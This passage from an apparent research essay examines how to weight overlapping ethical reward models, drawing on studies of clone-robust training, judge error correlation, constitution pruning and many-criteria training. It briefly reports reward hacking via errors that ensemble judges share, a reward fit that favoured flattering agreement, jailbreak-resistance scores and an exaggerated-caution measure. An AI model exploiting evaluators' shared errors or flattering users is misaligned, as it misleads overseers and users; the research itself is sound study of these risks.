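Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In training, each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Suppose the space is a square with answers at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the copy and the original share the rest. Procaccia and colleagues prove that training with these weights is robust to approximate clones if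 every annotator's rewards change gradually across the space. For any tolerance, however small, adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes each learned reward by at most that tolerance, and the two answers' rewards differ by at most the same amount.

They tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions focused on romance, art or food. It also simulated annotators whose tastes followed the pattern in the proof, with romance, art and food in place of X, Y and Z. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-duplicates of those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 training runs. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset but art the highest on the second. With the weighted method, the average rewards stayed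 roughly the same and romance was highest on both. The result shows that the problem can occur with realistic text, but it comes from a single prompt with simulated annotators. Procaccia and colleagues say that it doesn't indicate how common such duplicates are.

The method protects against duplicate answers but not duplicate theories. Suppose the number of annotators who rank Y first doubles while the three answers stay the same. The Borda counts become 1.36 for X, 1.71 for Y and 1.43 for Z, so Y wins. The weights don't prevent this because they depend only on where the answers lie. If the answers are evenly spaced, the weighted method is identical to the standard one. Pooling comparisons from two deontological teams and one utilitarian team would double deontology's influence in the same way.

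One could use the same nearest-point weights for reward models instead of answers, but Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that this method can give near-copies very unequal weights. In the square, the copy at (0.9, 1) has a weight of 0.395, while the original at (1, 1) has only 0.025. This would be harmless for two deontological models as long as their scores matched, but if their scores differed for some unusual action, one model would have almost no influence.

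### Which distance, measured on what?

Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the user, and this choice is difficult for reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares reward models by Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs of items that two models rank in opposite orders. Kendall's tau suits that comparison because the models' scores differ strikingly in scale and range. But the distance between the earlier strict and lenient deontological models is zero, even though their different scores can change which action has the higher quantile.

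The measures can give very different results for the same pair of models. Two deontological models, one moderate and one absolutist, might give the same scores to 99 of 100 test actions, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. On the last action, the moderate model gives 2 and the absolutist one gives −100. Kendall's distance between them is close to zero, because they order at most 99 of the 4,950 pairs of actions differently. But the last action lowers the correlation between their scores from 1 to about 0.33, so the formula in *Quark Medical Alignment* would treat them as largely separate.

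The overlap also depends on the number of test actions. In the worked example, the two deontological models were 0.4 radii apart, and their circles shared 75 percent of their area. With 100 test actions instead of two, balls at the same relative distance share only about 4 percent of their volume, so the two models would count almost as separate. The designer would need a radius about six times as large to restore the 75 percent overlap.

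Statisticians face a similar problem when they average over many overlapping models. Some use dilution priors, which give less initial weight to models that are close to others. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports a comparison of different priors, including a dilution prior, on the same data. The priors gave about equally accurate predictions but very different probabilities that particular variables belonged in the model. If predictive accuracy can't settle which weighting is right in economics, it is unlikely to do so for ethical reward models, whose designer has no outcomes to predict.

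Measuring similarity on the actions under consideration, as in the worked example, has its own drawback, because the ranking of A and B can then depend on a third action that people may not want to take. Suppose an action C is also available, and the two deontological models' scores for it differ by 0.4. With r = 0.5, this disagreement raises deontology's total weight from 0.239 to 0.289, so A's Q_0.25 falls to 2.2 and B ranks higher.

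A fixed set of test prompts avoids this, but it may leave out the cases that matter most. Suppose a strict and a lenient deontological model agree on every test prompt, so each gets a weight of 0.1, but the strict model scores A at 2 and the lenient one scores it at 6. At α = 0.15, the strict model has too little weight to set A's quantile, so A gets 5 and beats B, which gets 4. If all six models had equal weight, the strict model would set A's quantile at 2 and B would win. Agreement on easy cases thus keeps the only low score for A from affecting the quantile in a hard case, which is when a cautious rule is supposed to help. CVaR_0.15 still favours B, by 4 to 3. A designer who conserves deontology's credence would also give the strict model 0.1, but that weight would rest on a judgment about deontology and its versions, which the designer can defend or revise.

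Choosing test prompts on which moral theories are known to conflict would partly solve this problem, because it would distinguish many models that agree about everyday requests. But someone would have to know in advance where the theories conflict, and much of the appeal of similarity weighting was that nobody would have to study them.

### Agreement as evidence

Similarity weighting assumes that a model that agrees with others adds little, which is true of a copy but may be false of a theory that reaches the same verdict from different premises. Suppose two advisers each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the advisers make mistakes independently and agree, the probability that they are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. If the second adviser merely repeats the first, their answers look the same, but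 the probability stays at 70 percent.

Someone who becomes more confident that lying is wrong because theories based on duty, character and care all condemn it is treating their agreement as evidence, as if they were independent advisers. Similarity weighting would instead give those theories less weight because they agree. However, moral theories don't have known success rates as advisers might, and philosophers could dispute whether their mistakes are independent.

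The running example shows the effect even without a duplicate. With r = 1 and the original five models, the virtue model gets a weight of only 0.155 because its scores lie between those of the contractualist and care models. The utilitarian and deontological models, which have no close neighbours, get 0.230 each. At α = 0.22, these weights switch the choice under the quantile from A to B. The method therefore gives more weight to models with unusual scores, and a badly trained model whose scores resemble no other model's would receive a full share.

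Reward models can also give similar scores for reasons unrelated to ethics. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* finds that reward models appear to inherit idiosyncratic biases from the language models they are built on. The choice of base model might therefore make models of different moral views look alike, or models of the same view look different. A designer could reduce this problem by training all the ethical models from one base and measuring only the differences that remain. Even then, the designer couldn't tell from the scores whether two models agree because one team copied the other or because two traditions converged, and would have to ask where the models came from.

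Statisticians can sometimes avoid judging how similar models are by using stacking, which chooses weights by how well the combined models predict data they were not trained on. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes stacking as immune to duplication. A copy gives the combination nothing new, so it cannot improve the predictions. For ethical reward models, the nearest equivalent would be to predict people's moral judgments. The weights would then measure how well each model helps to predict those judgments, not how likely its theory is to be true.

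### Credence first, similarity second

Similarity weights don't take credence into account. Tracy has 98 percent credence in prioritarianism, divided among 98 versions. If all the versions scored actions alike and only utilitarianism scored them differently, similarity weights would reduce prioritarianism's weight to about a half. Or suppose a designer has 0.05 credence in deontology and divides the rest equally among the other four views. At α = 0.15, A wins by 5 to 4. Similarity weights with r = 0.5 raise deontology's weight to 0.2, and B wins by 4 to 2. The designer may have had good reasons for doubting deontology, and its distance from the other views is no reason to dismiss them.

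Dilution priors first give a reasonable amount of weight to a whole cluster of redundant models and then spread it over the members, as *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) explains. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* mentions economists who used such priors so that each theory, rather than each statistical model, would start with equal weight. A designer of reward models can likewise set each view's total weight by credence and use similarity only to divide that total among the view's models.

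Under credence weighting alone, two extra copies of the moderate deontological model took weight from the absolutist one and raised A's CVaR_0.25 from −38.2 to −17.8. Similarity weights within deontology prevent this. The three moderate copies share 0.1 and the absolutist model keeps its 0.1, so CVaR stays at −38.2. Similarity weights don't establish that the absolutist version deserves half of deontology's credence, so if the designer has an opinion about the split, it should replace them.

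The designer still has to decide which models belong to which view, a decision that similarity weighting was meant to avoid. Changing the ball construction could bring in credence without that decision. The construction gives every location in the space the same vote, but a designer could give more votes to locations whose scores seem more plausible. Berriaud and Wattenhofer expect their conditions other than symmetry to still hold after this kind of change. The designer would then be distributing credence over possible scores for the actions, much as Carr proposed, and would need a common scale and an opinion about which scores are plausible before training any models.

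## What experiments show about redundant reward models and principles

No published study appears to have tested these proposals directly. A direct test would copy, split or merge ethical reward models, combine them by a lower quantile or CVaR, and count how many choices change. The closest experiments shorten lists of principles, train on many criteria with a rule that is sensitive to low scores, or measure how often AI judges and reward models make the same mistakes. They make it likely that a designer's models would overlap a good deal, but none measures how that overlap affects a quantile.

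### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers often ask several language models to grade the same answers and then take a majority vote. These judges are prompted, not trained as reward models, but they do much the same job. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information nine judges from seven model families provide. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge counted as wrong if it differed from their most common label.

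Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a list of ones and zeros and computed the correlation between every two lists. The average over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The effective number of judges is how many independent judges would give an average with the same variance as the panel's. For this panel it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The formula comes from survey statistics. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of k independent errors has variance σ²/k, while the average of k errors with correlation ρ has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, about 2.6 here, however many judges join the panel.

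All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong less than once. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. On two other datasets, the effective numbers were 2.35 and 2.48, and the best judge beat the panel on both.

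Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the same formula to judges that pick the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, which they made by giving five freely downloadable models two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs with a known better response, the average error correlation was 0.206, so the ten were worth 3.51 independent judges. They also compared several panels on a smaller set of 400 pairs:

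| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five downloadable models | 0.63 | 0.18 | 3.75 | 0.603 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0.933 |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 0.900 |
| The same six and five judges from downloadable models | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 0.915 |

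The panel with the lowest effective number has the most accurate majority vote. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict a vote's accuracy, and that an effective number of 3.5 doesn't mean three or four judges could replace the ten.

Results are mixed on whether designers can identify redundant judges by their origin. On the main dataset, error correlations were 0.078 lower within a model family than between families, while on another dataset they were 0.19 higher. Frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among the Gemini models. A designer who merged models only when they came from the same company would therefore miss much of the overlap.

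### Shared errors and shared moral verdicts

Both studies depend on an answer key. The three frontier judges in the table agree on most pairs because they are usually right, but the formula excludes this agreement and counts only shared mistakes. Moral views have no agreed answer key. A designer could correlate the views' scores instead of their errors, but then easy cases on which utilitarians and deontologists agree would make the two views look redundant.

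The problem already appears with safety judgments. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses that people compared for safety, the same three frontier judges matched the human labels 71 percent of the time and had an effective number of 1.37. Some of their shared "errors" may be mistakes, while others may reflect a defensible standard of safety that the annotators did not share, but the correlation is the same in both cases.

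The formula can also give absurd results when applied to moral views. It counts two judges with an error correlation of −0.5 as four independent judges, which makes sense for errors because opposite errors cancel out. But if a utilitarian and a deontological model have a correlation of −0.5, the designer still has only two moral views.

The effective number also doesn't identify which view has the extra models. Suppose the scores of the five views in the running example are uncorrelated across a large set of actions. If the designer adds a copy of either the deontological model or the care model, one of the 15 pairs of models has a correlation of 1, so the average correlation is 1/15 and the effective number falls from 5 to 4.5. But with equal weight per model, only the deontological copy switches the choice under Q_0.25 from A to B.

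The two studies are more relevant when several reward models represent one view, because those models estimate the same thing and can make mistakes about it. In Kohli's panel, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, and nine were equivalent to 2.18. If a designer increased the number of deontological models from five to nine and their errors were as correlated as the judges' errors, the gain would be equivalent to adding about a fifth of an independent model. If four other views had one model each and all models were weighted equally, the same change would raise deontology's total weight from 56 to 69 percent. This is a good reason to fix a view's weight before deciding how many models to train for it.

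### What averaging removes from an ensemble

Reward models share mistakes too, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five language models pretrained with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracies on held-out data was at most 1.2 points. But when each one picked the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time. A designer who measured similarity by accuracy alone could therefore badly overestimate how often reward models agree on the best response.

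Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model. Some failures remained because every member rewarded them. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and systems trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. Taking the minimum score worked worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus a standard deviation. This is weak evidence about using the minimum across moral views, because a low deontological score may accurately reflect what deontology implies rather than being an error.

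Standard training on comparisons determines only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding any constant to a reward model's scores for a given prompt doesn't change how well it fits the data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the median and minimum are meaningless if these constants differ between models, and the same is true of the quantile and CVaR. They solved this by adding a penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. For ethical reward models, this penalty would remove important information. If both responses violated a deontological theory, its model's scores would be centred on zero, just as they would be if both complied, and the designer would lose the low scores that a cautious rule is meant to take into account.

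Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors survive when one averages an ensemble. In their simplest case, each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own, and these parts are independent. With J judges, the average has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Suppose the shared part of the judges' error has variance 1 and each judge's own part has variance 4. The error variance of the average is then 1.8 with five judges and 1.08 with fifty, and it never falls below 1. The expected disagreement among the judges depends only on their own parts. With five judges it is 3.2 with or without shared error, so low disagreement is not evidence that the judges are right.

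They also prove that nobody can detect the shared part of the judges' error from the scores alone. If all the judges favour a confident tone, their scores would be the same whether confidence makes a response better or they all overrate it. Telling the difference requires an independent measure of quality, preferably two with unrelated errors, because noise in a single measure looks just like an error that all the judges share. In mathematics, a program that checks exact answers could serve as one such measure, but ethics has no obvious equivalent.

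The lower quantile and CVaR don't solve this problem either. An error that raises every model's score for an action by the same amount raises the mean, minimum, quantile and CVaR by that amount. This is true for any choice of weights, so none of the three proposals for weighting models would help. If all five models in the running example overrated the cautious half-measure B by one point, B's Q_0.25 would rise from 4.5 to 5.5, and B would beat A.

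Searching for high-scoring responses makes such errors worse. When a system picks the best of K responses by average score, Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the winner's expected overrating grows with √(2 log K). Excluding any constant bias for the prompt, the limit is 2.1 standard deviations of the average score's error for ten responses and 3.7 for a thousand. This result concerns the mean, but training with an ethical reward model would also favor responses that the model overrates.

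### From 58 principles to 15

In constitutional AI, a language model compares responses using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train a system on the results. Such lists often contain several principles that ask for nearly the same thing. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a systematic way to shorten them. They collected 185 principles and had the language model Llama-3-8B use each one to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations. They recorded whether each choice matched people's choice, then linked principles whose records were correlated. The principles formed six groups. The researchers kept the 14 principles that were not redundant, stayed in the same group across resamples of the data, and had strong enough links to the rest.

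To see whether a shorter list changes a model's behaviour, they applied the method to the 58 principles of a constitution by the AI company Anthropic and kept 15. They then tuned one model with principles drawn at random from all 58 and another with the 15 they kept, using 11,230 conversations.

| Test | 58 principles | 15 principles | Untuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.447 |
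| Exaggerated caution (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.560 |
| Handling misuse (higher is better) | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.492 | 0.484 | 0.460 |

The model with 15 principles was clearly better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards, and did about as well on the rest. The improvement could have come from removing overlap, from having fewer principles, or from the particular principles that were kept. The researchers tuned only these two models, and distinguishing between these explanations would require a third model tuned on 15 principles chosen at random.

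The shorter list also has some overlap, since four of its 15 principles concern cultural sensitivity. If training drew on every principle equally often, their combined share rose from 7 percent (4/58) to 27 percent (4/15). Shortening a list therefore changes the weights of the remaining principles. A judge compared each tuned model's responses with the baseline's on 300 prompts. On all four of these principles, the model with 15 principles beat the baseline 3 to 6 percentage points more often than the model with 58 did. With so few prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

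The experiment also did not test a quantile, because each training comparison used a single principle, so no rule combined several scores for one response. The effect resembles pooling comparisons from several moral views, where each view's influence depends on its share of the data.

### Repeating a principle in a prompt

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's choices between responses and searches for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce those choices. A language model proposes many candidate principles, a program groups similar ones and keeps one from each group, and another step tests how well each remaining principle predicts the choices. The best few, usually five, form the constitution.

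One experiment left out the steps that remove duplicate principles. The table shows how often a language model guided by the resulting constitution agreed with the original choices, averaged over six runs.

| Choices to reproduce | Duplicates removed | Duplicates kept |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Preferences that language models already share | 92.2% | 93.9% |
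| The same preferences reversed | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, reversed | 66.4% | 70.0% |

These are the figures the paper reports, though its discussion swaps the direction of the first two results. None of the differences is much larger than its standard error, so the experiment doesn't show that duplicates help or harm. By contrast, leaving out the steps that test the principles lowered agreement on the last dataset from 66.4 to 40.8 percent.

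Findeis and colleagues suggest that repetition may help when a language model resists a principle, as it probably does when the principle tells it to prefer the worse response. If they are right, repeating a principle in a prompt works somewhat like copying a reward model under equal weighting. The repeated principle also takes one of the few places on the list from a different principle. But nobody sets the weight of a sentence in a prompt, so the experiment can't distinguish conserved weight from equal weight.

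### Dividing a constitution into separate items

Other developers are making their lists of principles longer. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 items that a judge can score separately. They split any item that combined different behaviours. For example, they replaced "political balance" with one item for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and another for right-leaning ones. A response that argues both sides well and one that argues neither can be equally balanced, but they score differently on the two new items. Splitting a principle can therefore add information, unlike copying a reward model.

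About 60 percent of the 329 items concern helpfulness or avoiding harm, because the constitution discusses these at length. If every item had equal weight, a subject's influence would depend largely on how long the constitution discusses it. Gaebler and colleagues avoid this by fitting the weights. They used the 89 items that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust, and chose weights so that the weighted sum of scores reproduced a language model's rankings of responses. If two items always have the same score, only the sum of their weights affects the reward. Duplicating an item therefore doesn't change its total weight, unless the fit penalizes large weights.

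This solution suits a weighted sum better than a quantile. A quantile needs weights that are positive or zero, but fitted weights can be negative, as they should be for items that describe bad behaviour. The fitted weights also reflect the language model's preferences. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the fit rewarded flattering agreement with the user, although the constitution discourages it.

With equal weights, a quantile would depend heavily on the number of items. At α = 0.01, one failed item among 89 could determine the result, but among 329 it would take four. Gaebler and colleagues changed the weights of selected items but kept the list fixed, so their experiments don't show how a trained system would respond if the constitution were divided more finely or more coarsely.

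In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract separate principles from constitutions that members of the public wrote in their own words. One person's statement, for example, yielded principles about being friendly, avoiding unethical responses and remembering the user's preferences. The researchers then grouped similar principles with a method meant to keep every sizeable group of values represented. The method counts principles, so someone who lists six contributes six times as many points as someone who lists one. To give each person equal influence, a designer would have to divide each person's weight among their principles.

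The final constitution had ten principles, five from these public statements and five from the reasons people gave for preferring particular responses. Each source got half the places however many candidates it produced, much like a moral view under credence weighting. In a survey, 41 of 51 people personally preferred this constitution to one that the researchers generated with the method of Findeis and colleagues. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, they showed little preference for either set, so rating principles individually may not show how merging or splitting them affects the whole list. But the two constitutions used different data and different grouping methods, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of removing duplicates.

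### Training on up to 17 criteria

The experiments of Montero and colleagues at Apple come closest to cautious training with many overlapping signals. Besides the soft minimum and the rival it beat, the mean of standardized criteria, they tried other rules, including one that skips separate criteria and asks the judge for a single overall grade. The table gives the scores of their 14-billion-parameter models on HealthBench, the test of medical answers:

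| Reward used in training | Best score during training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One overall grade | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| Mean of standardized criteria | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.254 | 0.217 |

Using the overall grade amounts to merging every criterion into one. Its best score was only 0.012 below the soft minimum's, which is less than the soft minimum's standard deviation between runs (0.017). The soft minimum's advantage was larger at the end of training, but the overall grade's final scores varied so much between runs that this comparison is uncertain too. The judge also didn't calculate the overall grade from the separate criteria, so the two methods differ in more than how finely the criteria are divided.

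The number of criteria varied only between questions. The researchers did not train on the same question with more or fewer criteria, or add a duplicate criterion, so their results don't show whether the benefit of caution depends on how many criteria represent the same concern.

In another test, relevant to badly trained ethical models, the researchers flipped the weakest criterion's yes-or-no grades half the time, so that the grades carried no information. Under the minimum, this criterion's influence rose from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share, and under the soft minimum from 1.01 to 1.19. This fits the statistical argument that the minimum gives disproportionate influence to the noisiest model. The corrupted grades had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores, but the researchers ran this test only on 3-billion-parameter models.

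### A direct test

The missing experiment would keep the moral views fixed and change only the number of models representing each one. Researchers could choose five views, give each a credence of 0.2, and train eight reward models for each view from the same base model. The same people should score the training responses for every view, with a few reference scores held fixed, so that the models share a scale. All 40 models would then score eight responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Half the prompts should be everyday requests and half cases where the views conflict. Researchers should report results for each half separately, because any rule for combining the scores would look stable where the views agree.

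Scoring would take 640,000 calls to the reward models. After that, every comparison is arithmetic on the saved scores, so the researchers could test many combinations cheaply:

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Models for one view, with one for each of the others | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
| Kind of added model | exact copy, same data with a new random seed, different version of the view |
| Weights | equal per model, conserved credence, credence divided by similarity |
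| Rule | mean, minimum, soft minimum, quantile, CVaR |
| Level α, for the quantile and CVaR | 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 |

The main result would be the share of prompts for which the top-ranked response differs from the one chosen when each view has a single model. If that share were 5 percent, researchers could estimate it to within about one percentage point using 2,000 prompts. They should copy each view's model in turn, since copying deontology can have a very different effect from copying the ethics of care.

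Some results are predictable from the definitions. Exact copies with conserved weight should change nothing under any of the rules, so any change would reveal a software fault, such as an interpolated quantile. With equal weights, changes under Q_0.25 should jump when one view gets its second model, and changes under Q_0.5 when it gets its fourth, while CVaR should usually shift more gradually. Once that view has eight models, each of the other views should be too diluted to set Q_0.1 alone.

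We can't predict from theory how often real ethical models differ enough, and lie close enough to a threshold, for the choice to change. Two controls would help interpret a count of changed choices. The researchers could replace a view's only model with another trained on the same data from a new seed, which keeps the number of models fixed and shows how many choices change through training noise alone. They could also compare eight versions of a view with one model that gives their average score. The mean can't change in that comparison, so any change under another rule would come from dividing the view rather than from a shift in what it recommends.

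If dividing a view while keeping its total weight fixed changed no more choices than a new random seed does, designers could reasonably set credences for broad views without worrying about how finely to divide them. If it changed many more, weighting by credence would not be enough, and anyone using a quantile or CVaR would have to justify a particular division. Neither result would show that the changed choices are worse, because that depends on which moral view is right.

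Choosing among eight fixed responses may understate the effect on a system trained with these rewards. The researchers could test the combinations that differ most using the procedure of Gaebler and colleagues, who keep the prompts and candidate responses fixed, change only the reward that selects among them, and train a model on the selected responses. Repeating this with 8, 64 and 512 candidates per prompt would show whether the number of reward models matters more when the search for high scores is stronger.
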